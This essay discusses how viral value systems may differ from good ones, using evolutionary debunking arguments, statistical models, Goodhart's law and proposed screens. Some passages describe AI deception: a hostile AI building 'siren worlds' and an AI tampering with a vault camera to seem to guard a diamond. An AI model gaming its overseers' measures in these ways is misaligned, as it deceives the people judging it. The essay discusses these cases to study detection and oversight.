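Someone judging a value may find that it became common because of something other than its merits. Philosophers have asked whether this is a reason to doubt the value, mainly in discussions of biological evolution. Darwin remarked that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. They would presumably be as certain of this as people now are that they should care for their children.

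The philosopher Sharon Street built an argument against moral realism on this idea in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and a realist has to say how this influence relates to the moral facts. If the two are unrelated, our values could be right only by a remarkable coincidence. If the realist says instead that evolution favoured people who could recognise moral facts, Street replies that there is a better explanation. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, and would have had them whether or not caring for children was good.

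The same argument applies to selection on transmission. Suppose Ledger's followers are certain that recruiting others is the highest duty because the talkative version of Ledger outgrew the quiet one. They would be just as certain if there were no such duty, so their certainty is no evidence for it.

That takes away a reason to believe in the duty, but doesn't show that there is no such duty. Any other argument a follower has for it still deserves an answer. A belief can also spread partly because it is true. People who believe that cliffs are dangerous live longer and teach their children to be careful, but the belief helps them only because cliffs *are* dangerous. One test is whether a value would have spread just as well if it were mistaken. Ledger's duty to recruit would have, unlike the belief about cliffs.

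Some realists, including David Enoch, answer Street by arguing that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushes creatures to value their own survival, and so roughly in the right direction, without their having to detect any moral facts. This avoids the coincidence, but it assumes the value that is in doubt. A follower of Ledger could argue in the same way that archives are good, and that selection for loving archives has therefore led people to the truth.

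Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that evolution undermines many moral intuitions, but think it doesn't undermine impartial concern for everyone. Natural selection favours people who put themselves and their families first, so it can't easily explain why anyone believes that a stranger's wellbeing matters as much as their own. They suggest that people reach this belief by reasoning.

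Cultural selection weakens their argument. A religion or movement that values all people equally can recruit anyone, while one that values only a single tribe can't grow beyond it. Universal concern might therefore have spread because it helps movements convert strangers. That origin wouldn't refute universal concern, just as Ledger's history doesn't refute the duty to recruit. But defenders of universal concern have to rely on their arguments for it, and can't treat its freedom from *genetic* selection as proof that reason produced it.

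If judges debunk every value by pointing to its history, they will have no values left to judge by, because their own values also have histories, and people kept and taught many of them for reasons other than merit. Debunking is more useful for comparing values whose histories differ. A value that people kept after hearing serious objections, when they could have dropped it without penalty, has a better history than one that spread by conquest or by frightening children. This comparison can be unfair to a value that happened to have bad supporters, so a bad history is a reason to examine the arguments for a value more closely.

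Street's argument is less of a problem for a subjectivist. If nothing is good independently of people's attitudes, there are no moral facts that selection could have missed, and every attitude has some cause. Ana may learn that she loves music because her parents played it every evening, and go on loving it. But if she had joined Ledger and then learned how its duty to recruit arose, she might no longer feel bound by it. That would be some evidence that her reflected values don't include the duty. If she still felt bound, that would be weak evidence that they do, since a strong enough trap would also leave her feeling bound.

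## Calculating how often a highly viral value system would be good

Even if Neyman is right that more viral value systems tend to be somewhat better, the share of the most viral ones that are good depends on how strongly virality and goodness are correlated and on how rare good value systems are. Simple models can show how these two factors combine, but the numbers in them are only illustrative, because nobody has scored a sample of value systems for virality or goodness.

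### One correlation

We give each value system a score V for virality and a score G for goodness, both on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On each score, about one value system in 740 gets 3 or more. We also assume that the scores are jointly normal, so the correlation r fully describes the relationship between them. If r is 0, knowing a system's virality doesn't help predict its goodness, and if r is 1, the two scores are always equal. For comparison, *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* (2026) cites research that found a correlation of about 0.19 between conscientiousness and job performance.

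Under these assumptions,

G = rV + √(1 − r²) × Z,

where Z stands for everything else that affects goodness. Z has the same bell curve and is independent of V. If r is 0.5, a value system with a virality of 3 has G = 1.5 + 0.866Z. To reach a goodness of 3, it needs a Z of at least 1.5/0.866, or 1.73. Only about 4% of a bell curve lies above 1.73, so it has a 4% chance.

The table gives the chance that a value system with a virality of 3 reaches various levels of goodness.

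| Correlation | Goodness of at least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 28% | 4% |
| 0.9 | Over 99% | 95% | 25% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of reaching a goodness of 3 rises from one in 740 for a randomly chosen value system to about one in 25 for a highly viral one, an increase of about 30 times. If only a narrow range of values is good, most highly viral value systems can therefore fall outside it even when virality is strong evidence of goodness. Even a correlation of 0.99 gives only a 42% chance, because the average goodness at a virality of 3 is 3r, where r is the correlation, and this is below 3 unless the correlation is perfect. With a broader target, such as the sixth of all value systems that score at least 1, a correlation of 0.5 is enough for most highly viral value systems to fall within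 it.

People can easily overestimate these chances from a graph. If we plot goodness against virality, the points form a tilted ellipse, and people tend to follow its long axis, which would match a virality of 3 with a goodness of 3. Neyman explains in *How much do you believe your results* (2023) that the best prediction is a flatter line, with as much of the ellipse above it as below it at each level of virality. At a correlation of 0.5, that line predicts a goodness of 1.5 for a virality of 3.

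### How many would be bad?

The 96% that score below 3 aren't necessarily bad by Neyman's definition. His thresholds compare the worth of two value systems, so we also need to know how quickly worth falls as the goodness score falls.

Suppose perfect reflection would lead Ana to a value system with a goodness of 3, and worth falls tenfold with each standard deviation drop in goodness. A value system is then bad for her if its goodness is 1 or less, and good if its goodness is at least 2.7. If the correlation between virality and goodness is 0.5, a value system with a virality of 3 has a 28% chance of being bad and an 8% chance of being good. If the correlation is 0.3, it has a 54% chance of being bad and a 3% chance of being good.

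If worth only halves with each standard deviation drop in score, a value system is good at a score of 2 or higher and bad only below about −3.6. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance of being good rises to 28%, and the chance of being bad is practically zero. Two people could therefore agree about the correlation but disagree about whether traps are common, because one thinks small departures from the best values reduce worth far more than the other does.

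### Why the extremes come apart

In the normal model, the most viral value system is unlikely to be the best one. Gregory Lewis describes the general pattern in *Why the tails come apart* (2014), using tennis as an example. Elite players serve very fast, but those with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time.

He explains this with an imaginary world in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are 3 above. None of the ten is likely to be outstandingly conscientious, but several of the 500 probably are, and those several end up richer than the ten. Similarly, a good value system needs other qualities besides those that make it viral, and the larger group of slightly less viral systems is more likely to include one with those other qualities.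 At a correlation of 0.5, 28% of value systems with a virality of 1 have a goodness of at least 1, but only 1% of those with a virality of 4 have a goodness of at least 4.

The more viral system should still be the better one on average, because in the normal model average goodness keeps rising with virality. Lewis would likewise still expect a basketball player who is 6′11″ to beat one who is 6′4″. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls a similar pattern "benign". As selection becomes stricter, the correlation among the remaining cases fades towards zero, but their average quality keeps rising. With an overall correlation of 0.5, the correlation among value systems with a virality above 3 is only about 0.15, although their average goodness is 1.6. A historian who studied only the most successful movements might therefore find almost no link between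 virality and goodness, and wrongly conclude that there was none among value systems in general.

### Two ways to become viral

Unlike the normal model, a model with two kinds of value system can produce the reversal that Neyman suggests might occur among the most viral value systems. Suppose 95% of value systems spread by merit and 5% by exploiting weaknesses, such as loneliness or the fear of death. Both kinds have an average virality of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for those that spread by merit and 2 for those that exploit weaknesses, because many attempts to exploit people fail badly while a few work extremely well.

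Out of 100,000 value systems, 95,000 spread by merit, and about 15,070 of these (15.9%) have a virality above 1. About 1,540 of the 5,000 exploiters (30.9%) also exceed 1, which is only half a standard deviation above their average. Exploiters therefore make up 9% of the value systems with a virality above 1. A virality of 4 is 4 standard deviations above average for systems that spread by merit, and only 3 of the 95,000 exceed it. For exploiters it is 2 standard deviations above average, and 114 of the 5,000 exceed it.

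We assume that goodness has a correlation of 0.5 with virality among the systems that spread by merit, and that exploiters are neither better nor worse than average.

| Virality above | Spread by merit | Exploiters | Exploiters' share | Average goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 5% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 15,072 | 1,543 | 9% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2,161 | 793 | 27% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 128 | 334 | 72% | 0.46 |
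| 4 | 3 | 114 | 97% | 0.05 |

As virality increases, average goodness rises at first and then falls almost to the average for all value systems. If exploiters were one standard deviation worse than average, it would fall to about −0.9. In the version in the table, the correlation between virality and goodness across all value systems is still 0.44, so a judge could measure that correlation accurately and still be quite wrong about the most viral value systems.

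The result depends mainly on exploiters having a larger standard deviation in virality. If both kinds had the same standard deviation, exploiters would make up 5% of the value systems above every threshold. Making exploiters rarer has a limited effect, since they would still be 78% of the systems above 4 if they were only 0.5% of the total. Systems that spread by merit could also have a higher average virality, but *Variance matters more than mean in the extremes*, a blog post on the mathematics, explains that this only raises the threshold above which the more variable group is the majority. If their average were 1, exploiters would be 47% of all systems above 4 and 91% of those above 5.

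If we swap the standard deviations so that merit has the longer tail, exploiters fall to 2.6% of the value systems above 1 and about one in 14,000 of those above 4. The most viral value systems would then be the least likely to be exploiting anyone.

We don't know which case is closer to the truth. Exploiters have an advantage because they can use manipulation as well as every honest method of persuasion. But people may learn to recognise manipulation, whereas a value system that improves its followers' lives can keep attracting their neighbours.

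Success can also build on itself. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* gives the example of Arnold Schwarzenegger, whose fame as a bodybuilder helped him become a film star, which helped him become governor of California. It argues that shared causes and feedback of this kind can make extreme qualities occur together far more often than a normal model predicts. Suppose one value system in a thousand transforms its followers' lives, which adds 4 points to both its virality and its goodness, and the two scores are otherwise unrelated. The correlation across all value systems is below 0.02, yet 47% of those with virality above 4 also have goodness above 4.

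### Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law applies to anyone who judges how good a value system is by how viral it is. Marilyn Strathern phrased the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

- Regressional effects occur because any imperfect measure also picks up other things. People who choose the most viral value system select for catchy slogans as well as goodness.
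- Extremal effects occur when the measure and the goal are related differently at extreme values, as in the two-route model.
- Causal effects occur when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Ledger's followers could win more converts by serving free dinners, and Ledger would be no better for it.
- Adversarial effects occur when people with other aims take advantage of the measure. If the public trusts popular value systems, anyone promoting a bad one has a reason to fake its popularity.

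*Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Garrabrant's earlier post on the subject, gives a good example of an extremal effect. Height generally helps at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Someone of extreme height probably has an unusual reason for it, unlike most tall people.

Regressional effects are easier to correct than extremal ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule, which in the normal model lowers the expected goodness from 3 to 1.5. Extremal effects are more dangerous because they often appear with little or no warning. In the two-route model, a judge who had seen only value systems with virality below 2 would have found that the more viral ones were better on average, and would have had no obvious reason to expect this pattern to reverse at higher virality.

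*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the sum of the goal and an independent discrepancy. If virality is the measure and goodness is the goal, the discrepancy is everything else that helps a value system spread. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, selecting more strictly for virality remains fairly safe. But if the discrepancy has a thick tail (extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve) and goodness doesn't, stricter selection improves average goodness only up to a point, after which average goodness falls back towards what people would get by choosing at random. If goodness has the thicker tail instead, virality becomes an excellent measure of goodness at the extreme.

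Under their rough rule for thick-tailed discrepancies, selecting fewer than the top 49% of cases can do more harm than good, even when the overall correlation is 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) gives an intuitive reason for the difference. On a bell curve, very high scores are so rare that an extreme total usually combines fairly high scores on both the goal and the discrepancy. With thick tails, one extreme score is more likely than two high ones, so an extreme total comes almost entirely from one of them. According to the post, using a normal model by default can therefore be very misleading. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about language models trained to score well on an imperfect measure of what people want.

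These results mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found this implausible, arguing that an expert's opinion of a proposal is normally a good guide to its quality, but would be no guide at all if the proposal contained superhuman manipulation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the discrepancy has its thickest tail among the worst options, ever stricter selection can make the average result worse without limit.

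### Siren worlds

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a similar danger in choosing between possible futures. He imagined a secretly hostile AI that must design future worlds for people to inspect. It produces a "siren world", which seems irresistible but hides enormous suffering where the inspectors won't look. Even without such an AI, a wide enough search through possible worlds would eventually find siren worlds. It would also find "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but seem better than they are.

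Readers objected that a world can be both attractive and good, so a high score doesn't by itself show that something is wrong. Armstrong answered by imagining two superintelligences competing for the higher score. One looks after people who are happy and free, and the other controls puppets that can display any feeling on command. An outside observer who can see only behaviour will probably score the puppets higher, because their controller can devote everything to raising the score. The argument is that deception can reach higher scores than real goodness can. It is strongest when observers can see only the surface, and weaker when they can live in a world for years before choosing it.

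The risk of finding an exploiter also grows with the size of the search. In the two-route model, the most viral of ten randomly chosen value systems is an exploiter 11% of the time, compared with 42% for the most viral of a hundred and 91% for the most viral of a thousand. Neyman's imagined AI, testing ideas on simulated people, would search through far more than a thousand. People who come across a few value systems in their lives run a much smaller risk, unless someone else has already searched for the most viral ones.

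### Updating on virality

A judge can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change her mind. She multiplies the odds she gave a claim before seeing the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In the original two-route model, the odds that Ledger is an exploiter start at 1 to 19. A virality above 1 is about 1.9 times as likely for an exploiter, so if Ana learns that Ledger's virality is above 1, the odds become 1.9 to 19, or a 9% chance. A virality above 4 is about 718 times as likely for an exploiter, so learning that would raise the odds to 718 to 19, or 97%. If Ana learns that Ledger's virality is above 2, she should expect Ledger to be better than she did before, but if she then learns that it is above 4, she should expect it to be worse.

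Neyman's strict threshold may lie in the alarming range. In the earlier illustration, an average value system permanently converts 1% of the people who consider it, and each additional standard deviation of virality triples the odds of conversion. A value system would then need a virality of about 4.2 to convert half of the people who consider it.

The starting odds matter just as much when judging whether a viral value system is good or bad. In the earlier toy model with ten independent factors, about 77% of value systems were bad, 0.4% were good and the rest were middling. Suppose good ones are 20 times as likely as bad ones to be viral, and middling ones five times as likely. Multiplying each share by these weights gives 77 for bad, 113 for middling and 8 for good. A viral value system would then have a 39% chance of being bad and a 4% chance of being good. Although virality strongly favors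 good value systems in this example, a viral one is still almost ten times as likely to be bad as good.

Ana may also be unsure whether merit or exploitation has the longer tail. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, and expects highly viral value systems to be equally common in both, she can average the results. A value system with a virality above 4 then has about a 49% chance of being an exploiter. She can update this estimate with evidence about how the value system wins people over. Suppose she finds that most of Ledger's converts checked its claims before joining. If she would expect this of 80% of value systems that spread by merit but only 20% of exploiters, the chance that Ledger is an exploiter falls to about 19%.

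## Choosing which value systems to consider, and how to test them first

Even if Ana has estimated that Ledger has a 19% chance of being an exploiter, she still has to decide whether to consider it. If she refuses everything with a similar risk, she may never meet anything better than the values she has now. In *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, Neyman describes this as a conflict between two goals for a society that is reflecting on its values, and he gives each a formal version:

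- **Thorough exploration:** a majority of people become informed in the next billion years, meaning that they consider at least one value system that is good for them.
- **Trap avoidance:** by the end of that time, more than half of the informed people have never considered anything that would be a trap for them.

These are modest goals. A society would meet both if 51% of its people became informed and 51% of those avoided every trap, although only 26% of its people would have considered a good value system and no traps. The 49% who never became informed could all be in traps, because the trap-avoidance goal doesn't count them. Informed people may also have bad values, since they can consider a good value system and reject it.

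Neyman thinks exploration requires something like a duty to listen. People should consider a value system they are offered if it might be much better than their own, or they will probably settle on their final values too early. But they can only be sure of avoiding traps if they never consider one, so they also have to refuse to consider some of the value systems they meet. They can't refuse every idea that strongly attracts them, because the best ideas will probably be viral too. They need a way to tell good viral ideas from bad ones without considering either.

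### How exploration and safety trade off

Suppose 1% of the value systems Ana encounters are good for her and 0.5% are traps, each of which captures 60% of the people who consider it. If she considers every value system she encounters, each encounter has a 0.3% chance of capturing her (0.005 × 0.6). After 200 encounters, she has an 87% chance of having found at least one good value system (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and a 55% chance of having avoided capture (0.997²⁰⁰).

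If she uses a screen that blocks 90% of traps but also half of the good value systems, the chance that at least one good system reaches her falls to 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The chance that she has not been trapped rises to 94% (0.9997²⁰⁰).

Unlike these figures, the last two rows of the table show how often she gets both results, assuming that people stop considering new value systems once a trap has captured them.

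| After 200 value systems | No screen | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| A good one has reached her | 87% | 63% |
| She is still free | 55% | 94% |
| She considered a good one before any trap captured her | 71% | 62% |
| She considered a good one and is still free | 48% | 60% |

The screen therefore improves her chance of being both informed and free. But if she could recognise a good value system when she considered it, and stopped exploring then, she would do better without the screen (71%) than with it (62%).

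Without a screen, a society of people like Ana would meet the exploration goal, since 71% would become informed. It would narrowly miss the trap-avoidance goal, because about 55% of those informed people would have considered a trap. With the screen, 62% would become informed and about 7% of them would have considered a trap, so it would meet both goals.

How long she explores also matters. Without the screen, her chance of being informed and free peaks at about 50% after 146 value systems, then falls as the risk of capture builds up. With the screen, it peaks at about 79% after about 570. A screen that rejects half of the good value systems can still be worth using, because it makes a longer search safer.

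These figures assume that each encounter is an independent draw from the same mixture, and that escaping one trap doesn't make Ana more likely to escape the next. If 60% of people were susceptible to every trap and the rest were immune, 62% would still be free after 200 encounters without a screen. If the 200 value systems were minor variations on 20, Ana would have only an 18% chance of meeting a good one and, without a screen, a 94% chance of staying free. The mixture could also get worse as people in traps recruit others. If 2% of the value systems she met were traps, her chance of staying free without a screen would be about 9%. The example also assumes that the screen works equally well on every trap, which would be false if someone had tested their trap against it beforehand.

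### Exploring when mistakes are permanent

Computer scientists face a similar problem with programs that learn by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error, although a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterward.

Without that assumption, thorough exploration can be disastrous. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses programs that must eventually learn to act as well as possible in any environment. Such a program has to explore every trap, meaning a situation with poor rewards and no way out, because the trap might contain a large hidden reward. Once the program is in a trap, all its options are equally bad, so any action counts as the best available.

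Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a general result of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). The program has to keep trying everything, because one more try of anything might bring the highest reward forever. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something with at least a small fixed chance of destroying it, it will eventually destroy itself. It can avoid this only by losing those opportunities, which they count as incapacitation. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't really offer near-perfect rewards forever. One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

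If Ana had an unlimited duty to listen, she would be in much the same position as this program. At a 0.3% risk per encounter, she would have only about a 0.2% chance of still being free after 2,000 value systems. At some point, she may do better to stop looking. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about AIXI, an idealised program that may stop exploring when it no longer expects the benefits to justify the risk.

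Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a program that can always abstain. Abstaining is safe, but the program learns nothing from it. They proved that a program which acts at the first opportunity, however unfamiliar the situation, can do infinitely badly on average, because there is no limit to how bad a single mistake can be. They also proved that if every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no program, however cautious, can guarantee good results, because it can find out whether acting is beneficial or disastrous only by acting.

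Their solution is to try only things fairly close to what already works, assuming that similar situations have similar results. Ana could likewise start with value systems close to her own and move outwards. But a small change to a value system can have large effects. If an otherwise ordinary religion added a single rule against considering alternatives, anyone who obeyed that rule perfectly could never leave. The best values may also be very far from Ana's own.

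Another option is to learn from someone with more experience. Cohen and colleagues designed a program, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely defers to the mentor. Its safety depends on the mentor not doing anything disastrous.

A mentor who has considered Ledger may not be much help to Ana. If he joined, his praise is weak evidence, and if he didn't, he may be one of the four in ten who escape. What happens to a group is more informative than what any one member says. Suppose 100 volunteers consider Ledger while living apart from everyone else, and 60 of them still believe it decades later. Everyone else would then have good evidence that Ledger is viral, though not that it is bad. But up to 60 people would lose their chance of better values,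 and the believers would probably want to return and recruit others.

### Listening only to people who keep listening

One reader of Neyman's memo suggested that people should have to consider a value system only if its followers accept a duty to keep listening to others. Before Ana considered Ledger, someone would check whether it forbade its followers to consider rival ideas. If it did, she would refuse to hear more.

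This test takes little effort and requires only a few facts about Ledger. It also makes mistakes less harmful, because someone who adopts a bad value system but keeps listening may later find a better one. Suppose 70% of traps and 10% of good value systems fail the test. In the earlier example, Ana would have about an 84% chance of meeting a good value system, an 84% chance of staying free and a 70% chance of both, compared with 60% for both under the original screen.

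The reader suspected that better-disguised traps would pass. A movement might praise open-mindedness but keep its followers too busy to read anything else, or accept criticism only from people who have studied its texts for ten years. If the test became common, versions of a trap that included praise for listening would also spread better than versions without it. Ana can look at how followers behave as well as what they say they believe. For instance, she can ask whether someone who studied a rival view and left would still be welcome at their dinners.

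The test would also reject good value systems whose followers treat a question such as whether slavery is acceptable as closed. Ana could avoid most of these errors by applying the test only to value systems that discourage new ideas on nearly every subject.

### Looking for conversions that happen for bad reasons

Neyman's most ambitious proposal is based on mechanistic anomaly detection, a technique his organisation has studied for checking AI systems. Suppose an AI system is guarding a diamond in a vault, and people judge its work from a camera image. The system could earn their approval by keeping the diamond safe, or by tampering with the camera so that the diamond only seems to be there. The image might look the same in both cases, but what happens inside the AI system should be different.

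The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sketches a way to detect tampering. Researchers would start with cases without tampering and find the normal reason the image shows a diamond. They would then test whether the same explanation applies in a new case.

Neyman imagines doing the same for human minds once AI can simulate people and researchers understand brains well enough. A simulated Ana would consider Ledger while a monitoring system examined why she changed her mind. Ledger would pass if she followed an argument that seemed sound to her, but if it triggered some flaw in her brain, the system would flag Ledger before the real Ana heard about it. Unlike a ban on compelling ideas, this could let through a good value system that was also viral.

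One reader, mentioned earlier, doubted that anyone could list in advance the valid ways of arriving at a value. Anomaly detection partly answers this objection because it uses examples instead of a list. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a defender with a "trusted set" of cases in which an AI system behaved normally. The defender tests whether a new output comes from the same internal mechanisms as those cases.

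But someone has to choose the trusted cases, and this choice determines what counts as normal. If a committee in 1700 had chosen only changes of mind it approved of, the screen might have flagged a slave trader who gave up his trade after listening to the people on his ship. A trap could also work through normal mechanisms, such as trust in a friend, and look no different from an ordinary change of mind.

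The technique is still unreliable even on AI. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many kinds of detector on language models with unusual habits. Some detectors did very well on particular tasks, but none was effective for every model and task. The researchers thought the technique might already be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

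A more basic difficulty, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that current methods can show which features are active inside a neural network but not which mechanisms are at work. Anomaly detection needs a reliable way to tell mechanisms apart, though it may not need a full description of what each one does, which would make the task somewhat easier. Brains are harder to study than neural networks, because researchers can read every number in a network and rerun it as often as they like.

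Simulation also has problems. If the simulated people are conscious, every test of a trap could leave one of them stuck in it. The simulator's owner could use it to search for new traps.

Even a fairly good screen would make many mistakes. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 value systems are good and five are traps. A screen that stops 90% of traps and half of the good value systems would block, on average, 4.5 traps and 5 good ones, along with some of the other 985. Most of the blocked value systems would therefore not be traps, so they deserve another test.

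### Trying to bring converts back

The reader who suggested looking for irreversibility also thought that interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, might make it measurable. Researchers could let simulated people adopt Ledger and then see whether anything changed their minds. Suppose 1,000 copies of Ana consider Ledger and 600 adopt it. The researchers give those 600 counterarguments, new friends and plenty of time, and 590 still believe in it. That is 59% of the copies who considered it, which is above Neyman's threshold.

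The researchers could agree on this result even if they disagreed about which values are good. But, as before, the test would also flag firm commitments to good values.

The result also depends on what the researchers are allowed to do to bring people back. If they are allowed to edit a simulated brain directly, they can probably reverse any conversion, and every value system will pass. If they can use only honest arguments, some converts may stay because Ledger's followers have better answers. A method of persuasion strong enough to free people from any trap could easily create a new one.

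A short test can also make conversions look more permanent than they are, because a small yearly loss of converts adds up over decades. The researchers might therefore have to simulate very long lives before calling a conversion permanent.

### Proofs that don't reveal the value system

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that two balls are different colours, without telling him which is which. Bob holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

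Neyman describes how people might use zero-knowledge proofs on value systems, an idea that came partly from MacAskill. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a good value system should have some property P, and Alice says she has found one that does. She may be telling the truth or trying to expose Bob to a viral idea. If she gives him a zero-knowledge proof that her value system has P, he can believe her without learning the system's details.

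The proof is useful if P is much more common among good value systems than among traps. Suppose 90% of good value systems have P and 10% of traps do. In the earlier example, good value systems are twice as common as traps, so the proof raises the odds that Alice has found a good one rather than a trap from 2:1 to 18:1.

It is hard to find a property that is both precise enough to prove and closely connected to goodness. Alice and Bob might write value systems as computer programs and let P be the property of giving the same answers as Bob to a thousand moral dilemmas. If none of the dilemmas involved galaxies, Ledger could have this property and still require its followers to fill galaxies with archives. A property that only good value systems had would solve this, but Bob would need to know most of what he hoped to learn from reflection before he could state it. He should also choose P before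 talking to Alice, in case she steers him towards a property that her value system has.

Bob then has to decide what to do with a value system he has never seen. If he considers it, P is his only protection. He could let an AI system act on it without looking at it himself, but few people would give up control of their future that way.

### Making every idea less viral

Neyman also suggests designing the reflection process so that all ideas become much less viral, but he doesn't say how. A society might require people to wait several years before making a permanent commitment, or have them learn about a new value system from people who disagree about it. It could also encourage people to study an idea thoroughly without feeling that they must act on it. The experiments on political persuasion give some reason to expect that waiting would help, since most of AI's effect on opinions had faded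 within ten months.

This approach doesn't require anyone to tell good value systems from bad ones. Suppose it cuts the odds of conversion to a tenth for every value system. A trap that used to capture 60% of the people who considered it would then capture 13%. With no other screen, Ana's chance of staying free after 200 encounters would rise from 55% to 88%, and she would still have an 87% chance of meeting a good value system.

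But good value systems would also convert fewer people. If they too previously converted 60% of the people who considered them, the chance that at least one would convert Ana, ignoring traps, would fall from 70% to 23%. Neyman's exploration goal wouldn't reflect this loss because it counts people who consider a good value system, whether or not they adopt it.

A society would do best with measures that weaken manipulation more than they weaken good arguments. A waiting period might do this, because a sound argument is still sound a year later, when the excitement of a weekend retreat has worn off. It would help less against a trap that wins people over slowly, through years of friendship.

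### Using several tests together

A second test can make Ana safer or let her explore more value systems, depending on how she combines the results. Suppose each of her two tests blocks 90% of traps and half of the good value systems, and their errors are independent.

| Ana refuses a value system if | Chance that a good one reaches her | Chance that she stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Her only screen blocks it | 63% | 94% |
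| Either of two screens blocks it | 39% | 99% |
| Both of two screens block it | 78% | 89% |

Refusing only what both screens block gives her about a 69% chance of being informed and free after 200 value systems, compared with 60% for one screen. This rule is riskier if traps are more common than in the example. The result also depends on whether the screens make the same mistakes. A trap designed to look open-minded and to convert people through ordinary arguments might pass both the listening test and the search for bad reasons.

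### Parallel reflection and moral trade

A society could also accept that many people will fall into traps, and try to limit the damage. Neyman credits MacAskill with one way to do this. If people had 100 clever designs for a process of reflection but didn't know which would work, they could try them all at once in different parts of the universe. Even if only 10% of the regions reached good values and the rest ended up in traps, trade between the regions might leave the good values 90% satisfied across the whole universe.

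The trade would be a moral trade, which Ord (2015) defines in *Moral Trade* as a trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria wants to reduce animal suffering and Paul wants to reduce poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and she wouldn't give that much just to help the poor, but both think the deal makes the world better.

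Moral trade doesn't require anyone to know who is right. People in a region with good values and people in a region caught in a trap can reach a deal even if each group believes the other is the one in a trap.

Without trade, the plan mainly reduces risk. Choosing one of the 100 designs at random for the whole universe would give people a 10% chance of good values everywhere, while trying all 100 would let them expect good values in about a tenth of the universe. If value is proportional to resources, these options are equally good on average, so the improvement from 10% to 90% must come entirely from trade. If a tenth of the universe is enough to achieve most of what matters, trying all 100 is much better even without trade.

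An outcome of 90% requires very favourable deals. The ten good regions provide 10% of what good values could achieve, so the other 80% has to come from the 90 trapped regions, where good values would have to be about 89% satisfied.

This is possible if the trapped groups want something that takes few resources to provide. Suppose a group wants a shrine on every planet but doesn't mind what else happens there. People with good values could allow shrines on their own planets in return for a say in how the group uses the rest of its region. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also describes "hybrid goods", which satisfy two views with the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society whose members have both.

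Ledger's followers would be much harder to satisfy, since they want every available resource for archives. If people with good values can also always use more resources, each side loses something it wants whenever it gives up a galaxy, and good values may end up little more than 10% satisfied. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both value worship but worship different gods. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

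A trapped group may also refuse to trade. Its members might think it wrong to bargain with unbelievers, or might accept nothing less than everyone else's conversion. If the regions settle disputes by majority vote, 90 trapped regions would have no need to bargain and could ban what people with good values care about most.

Trade also requires contact, which could spread a trap to regions that have avoided it. To prevent this, the regions might have to communicate through AI negotiators that exchange only offers in a fixed format. Those negotiators would themselves need good protection against persuasion.

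Even willing traders have to trust each other. Ord distinguishes between trusting that Paul has really stopped eating meat and trusting that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal, and Victoria needs both. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would help Victoria trust that Paul has stopped. It would help less with the other kind of trust, because no contract can show what someone would otherwise have done. Ord points out that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop. A group caught in a memetic trap could likewise take up a much worse practice in the hope of being paid to stop.

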